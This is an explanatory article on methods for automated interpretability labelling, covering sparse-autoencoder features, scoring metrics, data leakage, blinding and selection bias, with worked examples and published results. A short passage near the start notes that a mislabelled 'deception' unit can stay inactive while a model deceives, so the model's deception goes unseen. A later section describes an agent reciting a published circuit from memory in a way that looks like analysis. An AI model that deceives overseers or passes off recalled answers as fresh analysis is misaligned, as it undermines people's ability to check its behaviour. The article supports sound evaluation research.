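# Blinding, leakage and validation in automated interpretability labelling

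## What an automated label claims and how it is checked

Automated interpretability labelling uses one language model to briefly describe what a part inside another language model responds to. Researchers first did this by hand, reading the passages on which a part was most active and writing down what the passages had in common, but large models have far too many parts for that. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to read the passages, write the descriptions and grade the results. An audit of that work, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), put the number of neurons with a description at about 300,000. Later projects label millions of parts.

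The subject model is the model under study, and a unit is the part of it to be described. The explainer is the language model that writes the description, which we call a label and many papers call an explanation. The scorer is the language model that uses the label to predict the unit's activity, so that researchers can grade the label. An auditor is a person or model that judges a finished label against evidence.

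Labels need to be accurate because people act on them. An engineer who wants politer output can search the labels for "politeness" and increase the matching unit's activation, which researchers call steering. A team checking a model for bias can search the labels in the same way. A developer may argue that a model behaved honestly in a test because the units labelled "deception" stayed inactive. A wrong label does the most damage in this last case, because a mislabelled unit can stay inactive while the model deceives, and the result looks the same as honest behaviour. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) recommends treating labels as tentative summaries and advises against relying on interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

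### Neurons, features and experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. A neuron is one entry in the intermediate vector that a layer computes from its input, and its activation on a token is the number in that entry. The architecture fixes the neurons, so they are easy to find, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions.

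A feature is a direction in a model's activations, and it usually draws on many neurons at once. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite a layer's vector as a few active components and then to rebuild the vector from those components. For a layer vector y, the activation of feature i is

f_i = max(0, w_i · y + b_i)

where w_i and b_i are numbers that the autoencoder learned in training. Some versions then keep only the largest few values and set the rest to zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with autoencoders that had several times more features than the input had dimensions, with fewer than 60 of them active at once.

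An expert is much larger than either. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, study a model with 128 experts in each such layer, of which the router selects eight per token. The output of the layer is a weighted sum,

y = Σ g_j E_j(x)

where x is the input, E_j(x) is the vector that expert j produces, and g_j is the router's weight, which is zero for every expert that the router passed over.

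Neurons and features give one number per token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) accordingly defines a unit as any function that turns an input into a single number. An expert gives a vector, so a researcher has to decide what "active" means before labelling it. Selection by the router is a weak criterion, because a selected expert may have little weight or produce almost no output. Herbst and colleagues use the length of the weighted output vector, g_j‖E_j(x)‖.

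### From activations to a label and a score

In an invented example, a researcher wants to label feature 4127 of a sparse autoencoder. The researcher runs the subject model over a few million tokens of text and records the feature's activation on each one. The activation is zero on nearly all tokens and highest on "violin", "cello" and "fiddle". The researcher gives the explainer a batch of these top-activating examples with the active tokens marked, perhaps 40 passages of 32 tokens each, as Paulo and colleagues use. The explainer returns the label "musical instruments".

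The next step requires held-out text, which is text that was not used to write or choose the label. The scorer receives the label and ten new passages. In simulation, the 2023 OpenAI method, the scorer predicts a value for every token, while in detection and fuzzing it answers yes-or-no questions about passages or marked words. In this simplified example, the scorer predicts one value from 0 to 10 for each passage, and 5 or more counts as "yes, the label fits". The activation column gives the feature's highest value in each passage.

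| No. | Passage | Activation | Prediction | Label fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She left her violin on the train. | 8 | 9 | yes |
| 2 | The cello came in a bar late. | 6 | 8 | yes |
| 3 | He sold his guitar to pay the rent. | 4 | 7 | yes |
| 4 | A trumpet woke the whole camp. | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 5 | The drums arrived in two vans. | 0 | 6 | yes |
| 6 | Police linked a string of burglaries. | 2 | 2 | no |
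| 7 | The rain had stopped by noon. | 0 | 0 | no |
| 8 | Shares fell two per cent. | 0 | 0 | no |
| 9 | Stir in the flour slowly. | 0 | 0 | no |
| 10 | The last bus left at ten. | 0 | 0 | no |

A human reader can see that the feature has something to do with strings and that the explainer's label, based mostly on examples of violins and cellos, names too broad a category.

### What the label claims

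Readers tend to infer three claims from a label such as "musical instruments", although a noun phrase by itself is not a claim. They infer that the feature is active on musical instruments, that it is active only on them, and that it makes the subject model treat the text as being about them. Each claim needs its own kind of test.

To test whether the feature is active on instruments, a researcher gathers or writes text that fits the label and looks at the activations. Huang and colleagues had a language model list words and phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. Passages 4 and 5 count against the claim that the feature is active on instruments. To test whether the feature is active only on instruments, the researcher searches a corpus for text on which it is active and checks whether that text fits the label. Passage 6 counts against this second claim.

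Someone who reads a page of top-activating examples and agrees that they are all about instruments has tested only whether the feature's strongest activations are on instruments. The reader can't learn from this page that the feature ignores trumpets and drums, because examples with those instruments never appear on it.

Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. Activations can show that a unit encodes a concept but not whether the rest of the model uses it, a distinction drawn by Huang and colleagues. Their test, adapted to the invented feature, starts with a task that the model already performs without error, such as completing "A violin is a kind of" with "instrument" and "A hammer is a kind of" with "tool". The tester runs the violin sentence and stores the feature's activation on "violin", then runs the hammer sentence and replaces the feature's activation on "hammer" with the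 stored value, changing nothing else. If the model now answers "instrument", the feature carries the concept in this task. If it still answers "tool", either the model does not use the feature here or other units carry the same information.

A related claim is that the feature makes the model write about instruments. Oikarinen and colleagues separate claims about input and output mathematically. An input-based label approximates the function from text to activation, and an output-based label approximates the function from activation to the model's output. A unit may need a different description for each.

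*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates these questions by giving every label four scores. Clarity measures whether the unit responds more strongly to text that a language model has written from the label than to ordinary text. Responsiveness makes a similar comparison on natural passages that a model has rated for the presence of the concept. Purity falls when unrelated passages also produce high activations, so it tests the claim that the unit responds only to the concept. Faithfulness measures how far changing the unit's activation can increase the share of output that expresses the concept. A label can score well on one measure and badly on another, which a single average would hide.

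All of these tests depend on choices that the label leaves open. For example, "musical instruments" may or may not cover "violinist" or "orchestra". Huang and colleagues treat a label as standing for a set of strings, which they approximate with a short list, and they acknowledge that it matters which strings are on the list. They also ask whether English is too vague for labels and suggest that a programming language might be better, a suggestion that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) highlight in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The tests also need a definition of "active". Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues count only the top share of activations, for example the highest 5%. Passage 6, with its activation of 2, is an error under the first rule but might not be under the second.

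### Measuring agreement

If any activation above zero counts as active, the table contains three true positives (passages 1 to 3, where the label fits and the feature is active), two false positives (4 and 5, where the label fits but the feature is inactive), one false negative (6) and four true negatives (7 to 10).

Precision is the share of label-fitting passages on which the feature is active, here 3/5, or 0.60. It measures how well the claim "active on instruments" holds. Recall is the share of active passages that fit the label, here 3/4, or 0.75. It measures how well "only on instruments" holds. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the label as a predictor of the unit.

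Neither number means much alone. The label "violins" would have a precision of 1 here and a recall of 0.25, while the label "any text at all" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so labels that are too narrow or too broad score lower. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. "Musical instruments" scores 6/9, or 0.67, compared with 0.40 for "violins" and 0.57 for "any text at all".

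Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on active passages (3/4) with the success rate on inactive ones (4/6), which gives 0.71. Guessing at random gives 0.5 on average, and so does answering "yes" to everything.

The other two measures use the predicted values and need no cut-off at 5. The area under the ROC curve (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic) is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the scorer ranks 20.5 of them correctly, for an area of 0.85. Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the activations a and the predictions p:

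r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, 2 and 4. The result is 72 / √(80 × 138), or 0.69. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would not change the score.

If we add 90 more passages like the last four, on which the feature is inactive and the scorer predicts zero, precision, recall and F1 do not change. Balanced accuracy rises to 0.86, correlation to 0.80 and the area under the ROC curve to 0.99, although the label and its three mistakes are the same. A score therefore depends on the choice of test passages as well as on the label.

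### How a check can go wrong

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the explainer or scorer by any route other than the label. The simplest route is overlap: if passages 1 to 3 had been among the explainer's examples, a label that only described those three sentences would score well on them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore require separate datasets for writing and testing labels. Other routes are harder to see. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that a language model may reproduce a published finding from memory or make an informed guess from the task, and that either can be mistaken for analysis of the component.

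In clinical trials, blinding means keeping secret which treatment each participant received. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, knowledge of the treatment can bias the measurement of outcomes, particularly subjective ones, and trials can blind the people who assess outcomes and analyse data as well as the participants. In labelling, blinding means withholding from the explainer, scorer or auditor what the researcher expects or hopes to find. An explainer told that the project is about deception may describe a feature for quotation marks as "reported falsehoods". Testing the label on fresh text does not remove this bias, since an auditor who knows the hoped-for answer can also read the new passages in its favour.

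A bad label can pass a weak test. For example, the label "any text at all" gets a perfect score on a test that measures only recall. Some tests can even be passed without a label. If the test builder always marked the middle word in active passages and some other word in inactive ones, the rule "say yes if the middle word is marked" would get every item right without using the label or the text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calls such rules explanation-free and proposes running them on the same items as the scorer, along with a shuffled label taken from another unit. By Chen's criterion, a score for the label "musical instruments" is evidence about that label only if it beats the best explanation-free rule and the shuffled label's score does not.

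## Choosing the explainer's examples and keeping them out of the test

An explainer reads very little of the text on which a unit is active. A unit active on one token in a thousand has about 10,000 active tokens in a corpus of ten million, and the explainer usually sees 10 to 40 short passages. Whoever picks those passages determines which parts of the unit's behaviour the label can describe. The same person also has to pick passages for the test, and most of the leaks below come from failing to keep the two sets of passages separate.

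### Strongest activations or the whole range

Most researchers show the explainer top-activating examples, because the pattern is usually clearest there. But the label then describes only the strongest activations. In the invented example of feature 4127, those were on violins and cellos. The researcher would have to sample weaker activations too to show the explainer the guitar (activation 4) and the "string of burglaries" (activation 2).

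In work first released in 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the explainer's examples for more than 500 features: the most strongly activating passages, a random sample of all active passages, and a sample spread evenly over the activation range. They tested each label on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive ones. The table gives the median scores. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors. The score is the area under the ROC curve when each passage's similarity to the label is used to predict whether the passage is active.

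| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Even spread over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from the whole range scored slightly better on two measures and slightly worse on the third. Scores varied far more between features than between methods. When the explainer saw only the strongest passages, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83.

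The results for each part of the activation range are more informative than the medians. Labels written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive text. All the labels did worse on weak activations, but those written from the strongest passages missed the most. A test on strong activations alone would not have shown this difference, and Paulo and colleagues point out that many earlier evaluations tested labels in roughly that way.

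For two features that they describe in detail, showing the explainer passages from the whole range of activation strengths improved one label and worsened the other. The first feature is active on "buffer" and related words. From the strongest passages, the explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. From the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television series about Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The second feature is active on text about food. The strongest passages led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both measures. Adding weaker examples led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession that scored 0.57 and 0.54, close to guessing.

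Adding more passages raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 with ten passages to 0.76 with 40, but the score was 0.75 with 60.

Later researchers have mostly kept using the passages with the strongest activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, showing the explainer 10 to 20 top-activating examples at a time. They note that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their labels might not describe. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, and Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also wrote labels from the strongest passages. Neither team was studying sampling, so their choice suggests habit and isn't evidence that this method works best. Labels made this way are best read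 as descriptions of strong activations, unless the test covered the rest of the range.

### What inactive examples add

Active passages alone can't show the explainer where a unit stops being active. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. An explainer given only active passages may produce the broad label because "stop" appears in every one. Adding "the bus stop was empty", marked as inactive, gives it evidence that the preceding word matters.

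Sawmya and colleagues describe a protocol in which the researcher gives the explainer two equal pools of text, one where the unit is active and one where it is not, and asks for the concept that appears only in the first. In their experiments, they left out the inactive pool and showed the explainer ten strong examples. They did not compare the two versions, so we can't determine from their results how the omission affected the explanations.

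The choice of inactive text also matters. Paulo and colleagues observe that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive passage will rarely contain the relevant word. Ten random passages about weather and share prices would give an explainer no information about "stop". Near misses, such as the trumpet and drum examples for feature 4127, are more useful. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among passages that activate features with similar directions, although they propose this for testing labels. A researcher who uses such passages for both explaining and testing has to divide them as carefully as the active ones, since an explainer given the trumpet sentence can write a label that excludes it.

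### One coordinate with several descriptions

A clear pattern in the strongest examples may come from the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early language model. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final-layer vector to represent the whole sentence. The team called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron, although these belong to a layer's output and so differ from the neurons described earlier.

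They collected 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each coordinate, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values in each corpus. For coordinate 221, the top Quora sentences were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The top sentences from the question-answering passages were about events on particular dates, including an air battle in September 1940 and talks about a football stadium in June 2006. In those from the novels, people took things out of pockets and briefcases. Researchers who each had only one of these corpora would have written confident labels that contradicted each other.

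To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. The sentences in a set either had the highest values on a randomly chosen coordinate, had the highest values along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or were picked at random from a corpus. Two annotators judged every set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranking or random.

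| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The annotators found patterns less often in random sentences than in the top-ranking sets, so the patterns in those sets were real properties of the sentences. But random directions produced such patterns as often as coordinates did, so finding a pattern in a coordinate's top-ranking sentences is no evidence that the model uses that coordinate for that concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a related result that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

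The last row also shows the risk of relying on one annotator. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%). The six annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could use the vectors to tell them apart. The furthest sentences in one corpus therefore have little in common with the furthest sentences in another. Coordinates had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

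Some coordinates carried information that held across corpora. The team divided the sentences into fifths by their value on a coordinate and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of words and coordinates, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far above the chance rate for four corpora at once. The top ten sentences were a poor way to find these relationships because a sentence touches on several concepts, and the coordinate may not track the most visible one.

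The study concerns whole-sentence vectors in one old model. The rates may differ for sparse autoencoder features measured on single tokens, but the problem for testing is more general. Fresh Quora questions would have confirmed the label "questions about the meaning of songs", because they come from the same narrow source as the questions that suggested it. Testing on separate passages protects against a label that fits only the explainer's examples, but a researcher needs a different corpus to find out whether the label holds for other kinds of text.

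### Scoring on the explainer's own passages

If the test reuses the explainer's passages, a label can score well by describing their accidental details. The label "String instruments in unhappy circumstances" would fit passages 1 to 3 of the earlier table but fail on a passage about a successful violin recital. Longer labels have room for more such details.

Researchers have published comparisons of autoencoder designs in which the scorer predicted activations on the same passages that the explainer had read. They hid the true activations from the scorer, but information about them could still leak through the label, which the explainer had fitted to those activations. If this inflates the scores equally for every design, the ranking of designs may still hold, but the scores don't measure how well the labels would do on new text.

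Other teams draw separate sets. Cui and colleagues ask the scorer about additional samples, and Sawmya and colleagues describe a protocol that requires a second pair of active and inactive pools, sharing no passages with the first. Choi and colleagues divide the whole corpus into three equal parts before looking for top-activating examples in each. Dividing the corpus first leaves strong passages in every part, whereas giving the explainer the 20 strongest passages in the corpus leaves only weaker ones for the test.

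Keeping the explainer's examples out of the test is difficult for rare features. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, and that half of those were never active. If the explainer needs 40 passages and the test needs 100 active ones, a feature with 200 active tokens has few to spare, particularly when several of them fall in the same passage. Using longer passages or a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data reduced the number of features that were never active. The features that are still rare need to be tested on a larger corpus, or their results need a note that the test was too small.

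### Near-duplicates across the split

Separate entries in a corpus can be almost the same text. Websites copy press releases, licences and recipes from one another, and two windows cut from one document may overlap. If "She left her violin on the train" is in the explainer's set and "She'd left her violin on the train" is in the test, the researcher is again scoring on the explainer's examples. The risk is greatest for units that respond to stock phrases, because most of the passages that activate them may be copies of a few originals.

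No one appears to have published a measurement of how much near-duplicates raise label scores. The closest evidence comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the same sentences recurred across the top ten lists of different coordinates. On the Quora corpus, the lists for all 768 coordinates had 7,680 places but only 4,551 different sentences, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. The most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places. The illusion persisted after these were removed, and even after the most unusual 10% were removed.

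These are repeats across units, so they don't show that any one label had an easy test, but they are a reason to split the corpus once for all units. If each unit had its own random split, the Snoop Dogg question would be an explainer's example for some units and a test item for others, which matters if the explainer later trains on the finished labels. A careful researcher would also remove passages that share long runs of words and keep all passages from one document on the same side of the split.

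### Labels copied from the prompt

Explainer prompts usually include a demonstration, with a few passages and a suitable label, to show what form the answer should take. In the demonstration used by Paulo and colleagues, the passages contain idioms such as "over the moon", and the label describes common idioms that convey positive sentiment. When a new set of passages is unclear, the explainer may borrow from that label and write that the text "conveys positive sentiment", even if the unit has nothing to do with sentiment.

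When an explainer copies words from a demonstration, its score often drops because those words don't fit the unit it is explaining. The copying can go unnoticed when the words are general enough to fit almost any text. It becomes a leak if the demonstration comes from a unit that is also in the test, because the explainer has the answer in its prompt. Researchers can prevent this leak by taking demonstrations from invented units or from units that they exclude from the results.

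Choi and colleagues took their demonstrations from 19 invented "neuron puzzles" with known answers and picked one at random for each prompt. They found that adding more demonstrations lowered the average score. They suggest that extra demonstrations make the labels less varied, leaving fewer good ones to choose from, but acknowledge that this can't explain why scores also fell when the explainer wrote only one label. Copying from the demonstrations might explain this drop, though neither they nor Paulo and colleagues measured how often explainers copy. Copying is easy to check for when demonstrations are picked at random. If labels share more wording with the demonstration in their own prompt than with the other 18, the explainer is copying.

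### Choosing the best of several labels

Explainers give different labels on different attempts, so researchers often request several and keep the one with the highest score. Choi and colleagues show five candidate labels for one neuron, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The highest-scoring label describes word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", while the others are about technical terms, capital letters or stability. Picking the highest score is sensible when the gaps are that wide, but the problem is what the researcher reports afterwards.

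Suppose that an explainer writes ten labels that are all equally good, and that each would score 0.70 on an unlimited supply of passages. On a small test set, the scores vary by chance, here with a standard deviation of 0.1 and independently for each label. The researcher keeps the highest. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is on average

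μ + σ × n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ(z) is the density of the standard normal distribution at z and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Any of the n labels can be the winner, which gives the factor n, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, which gives Φ(z)^(n−1). For ten labels, the integral multiplied by n is 1.54. The winner therefore scores about 0.85 on average, although it is no better than the rest and deserves 0.70.

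| Number of equally good labels | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess in the winner's score | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Averaging over many units doesn't remove this error. Repeating the procedure for 1,000 features gives a very stable average of 0.85, which is still 0.15 too high.

The remedy is to test the label on a third set of passages that wasn't used to write or choose it. The explainer writes ten labels from the first set, the researcher picks the one that scores best on the second, and the scorer tests only that label on the third. Luck on the second set doesn't affect scores on the third, so whichever label is picked, its expected score there is 0.70.

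Selection is still worthwhile when the labels differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner of ten will on average score 0.22 higher than a typical label. Half of that lead is luck, so when the winner is scored again on the third set, its average lead falls to 0.11, which is the real difference in quality.

Choi and colleagues used all three sets. They chose among 25 labels on the second set, using the 20 strongest passages and five random ones, and checked 100 neurons on the third. Scores on the two sets were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average, though scores on the third were often slightly lower. Most of the scores they report come from the second set, because testing every neuron again would have taken 116 hours of GPU time. Checking a random sample is a reasonable way to save compute. It shows roughly how far the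 average is off, but it can't correct the score of any single neuron.

They did use the third set to compare their labels with those of a human expert, who wrote about three labels per neuron. The machine's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. This comparison needed an untouched set because the best of 25 attempts benefits more from luck than the best of three. They also report that the winner's score rises predictably as the number of candidates grows. They measured this rise on the second set, so part of it is the effect shown in the table above.

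A pass mark is another form of selection. Sawmya and colleagues test each label on five active and five inactive passages and keep it if its F1 score is above 0.9. To pass, a label must get all five active passages right and at most one inactive passage wrong, which gives an F1 of 10/11, or 0.91. Missing one active passage lowers the score to 8/9, or 0.89, so every label in their main table scores either 0.91 or 1.00. If a scorer using a mediocre label answers each question correctly with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the label still passes about 24% of the time and is reported with a nearly perfect score. A second test of the labels that passed would identify many of these mediocre ones.

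The third set also loses its value with use. A researcher who sees a disappointing result, rewrites the prompt and tests again on the same passages is now using the third set as the second set.

### Explainers trained on existing labels

Requesting and scoring many labels for every unit is slow, so researchers have trained models to produce good labels directly. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. They used the trained model to label the whole Llama model, and trained a smaller explainer on its labels for 8,000 neurons. Scores rose at each step. But they had also trained the scorer on labels from a similar explainer, so it may have learned patterns particular to that explainer. They repeated the comparison with human labels using a scorer that had no such training. The machine labels' lead shrank from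 0.06 to 0.04, and they scored higher than the human labels on 65 of 100 neurons, down from 75.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the explainer no example passages. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to answer with the feature's existing label. The features came from autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website, and had been written by language models from activating examples. To test whether a model can explain its own features better than another model can, they trained both copies of Llama and other models as explainers.

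This explainer reads no passages, so the data has to be split by feature. The team held out 1,550 features, 50 for each of 31 layers. A language model judge compared each answer with the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator measured how well the answer predicted activations. The table shows both scores on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Source of the label | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation score |
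|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on its own features | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Llama's features | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama, best of five settings | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia label itself | 100 | 43.3 |

The third row is a check for near-duplicates among features. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scores 58.5, so much of the agreement is possible without understanding the new feature. The trained explainer scores much higher, which suggests that it learned more than how to look up similar features.

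The trained explainer also slightly outscored the labels it was trained on. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 100 answers that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of these to vague or incorrect Neuronpedia labels, 27% to the explainer and 11% to the judge. Another 18% concerned features active on less than 0.001% of text. The team also counts those as explainer errors, though hard ones to avoid, which brings the explainer's share to about 45%. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia's label described it as technical terms about computation, so the trained explainer received a zero for correctly answering that it marked comparisons and contrasts.

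The 43.5% is not an error rate for Neuronpedia, because the team looked only at complete disagreements, where a bad reference label is much more likely than usual. The audit also could not detect cases where the explainer had learned to repeat a reference label's mistake, because the judge would have scored those highly.

Suppose that 20 of 100 reference labels are wrong in a consistent way, for example because the original explainer saw only strong activations and described those features too narrowly. A new explainer that learns to repeat these errors will agree with all 100 references but be right about only 80 features. An explainer that describes all 100 features correctly will look worse, because it will agree with only 80 references. Training also encourages the explainer to repeat the errors, since it rewards reproducing the reference labels. Unpredictable errors do less harm because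 they have no pattern for the explainer to learn, so it may end up more accurate than its reference labels, as the simulation scores suggest.

Those scores are not fully independent evidence, because Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too. A stronger audit would draw answers at random, including those with the maximum score, and compare each one with the feature's activations instead of with another label.

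## Hiding the hypothesis from explainer, scorer and auditor

People and language models both need to be blinded to what the researcher hopes to find. Splitting the text doesn't do this, because it only keeps the test passages out of the explainer's examples.

### What to hide and what it costs

The explainer has to see the unit's activity, and the scorer has to see the label. Researchers can withhold most other facts, though some of them are useful context.

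| What to hide | From whom | What it could give away | What hiding it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sought | Explainer, scorer, auditor | The answer the researcher hopes for | The label may be too general for the research question |
| Reason for picking the unit | Explainer, auditor | The same concept, less directly | The explainer doesn't know which contrast matters |
| Unit's index | Explainer, scorer, auditor | A published label for that unit | Nothing |
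| Unit's layer | Explainer, auditor | Which published component it may be | A clue to the kind of pattern to expect |
| Task's name | Explainer, auditor | Published findings about the task | Experiments are harder to design |
| Experimental condition | Scorer, auditor | Which result would favour the researcher | Almost nothing |
| First label | Second reader | The first reader's conclusion | The second reader starts from scratch |

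Hiding the concept from the explainer can make its labels too broad, but asking for a second label after revealing the topic reduces this problem. Suppose a team studying contracts gets the label "legal language" for a feature that is active on termination clauses. The team saves that label, tells the explainer that the topic is contracts, and asks for a more specific one. It then tests both labels on the same held-out text.

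The team can also show the explainer a contrast without revealing what it means. For example, if a unit was more active when the model lied, the team can label the transcripts with lies "set A" and those without "set B".

Hiding the layer removes a rough guide to how much context to read. Liu and Han (2026) found in *ICA Lens* that interpretable directions in early layers mostly depended on a single token, while those in deeper layers depended on more of the preceding text. Giving readers long passages for every unit is a reasonable substitute for telling them the layer.

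Some automated pipelines reveal much of what the table suggests hiding. The hypothesis prompt in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes the component's identifier and the task context. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) asks a language model whether a feature relates to any of the studied topics, and requires the agent to align its hypothesis with them. One setting deletes features that don't match, so a researcher who used it couldn't cite the high share of on-topic features as a discovery.

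### When the explainer remembers the published answer

Hiding the layer and index matters most when someone has already published an analysis of the component. Haklay and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 against human analyses of circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for particular tasks. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

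In the best-known task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The published analysis of the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small sorts 18 heads into six groups, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues used this circuit, the corresponding circuit in another model, and circuits for four other tasks: choosing a later year, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

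For each component, the agent received the layer and head number, example prompts and some initial results. It could then run experiments, such as replacing the component's output with its output on a different prompt. It made about 14 tool calls per component. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published group descriptions. The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the human analyses. A simpler system that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well.

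The team then tested Claude's recall of the indirect-object circuit, giving it the circuit's name and one example but no experimental results or web access. Claude correctly named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, and it added two wrong heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

Someone reading the agent's analyses for signs of recall would probably have missed it. Claude never said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect even though it could recite the published ones.

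Besides relying on memory, Claude could take a shortcut by guessing. In the box-tracking task, it didn't recognise the published circuit, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example. Such guesses are easier when a task has few plausible solutions.

To find out how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results on the indirect-object task. They randomly permuted each set of results and blended the permuted version with the original:

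(1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result

The agent received the true results when α was 0 and only permuted ones when α was 1. Accuracy changed little for α up to 0.7 and fell substantially above that.

The 0.7 is a blending weight, not the share of results that were false. In an invented example, a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the permutation moves that 0.9 to the unrelated word "gravel". At α = 0.7, "gravel" has a probability of about 0.63 and "Mary" still has about 0.27. An explainer with no memory of the circuit could tell that "Mary" matters because it is in the prompt. Over several prompts, the random word would keep changing while a name from the prompt always scored well. The steady accuracy up to 0.7 could therefore come from either memory or careful reading of noisy evidence, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge.

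The fall of more than 0.7 supports their conclusion that memory alone can't explain the results, since an agent that recited the circuit from memory would have done equally well with permuted evidence. The fall doesn't rule out some influence from memory when the evidence was good, because memory and evidence then pointed to the same answer. The agent was also prompted to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have reported what the permuted results seemed to show even if it remembered the right answer.

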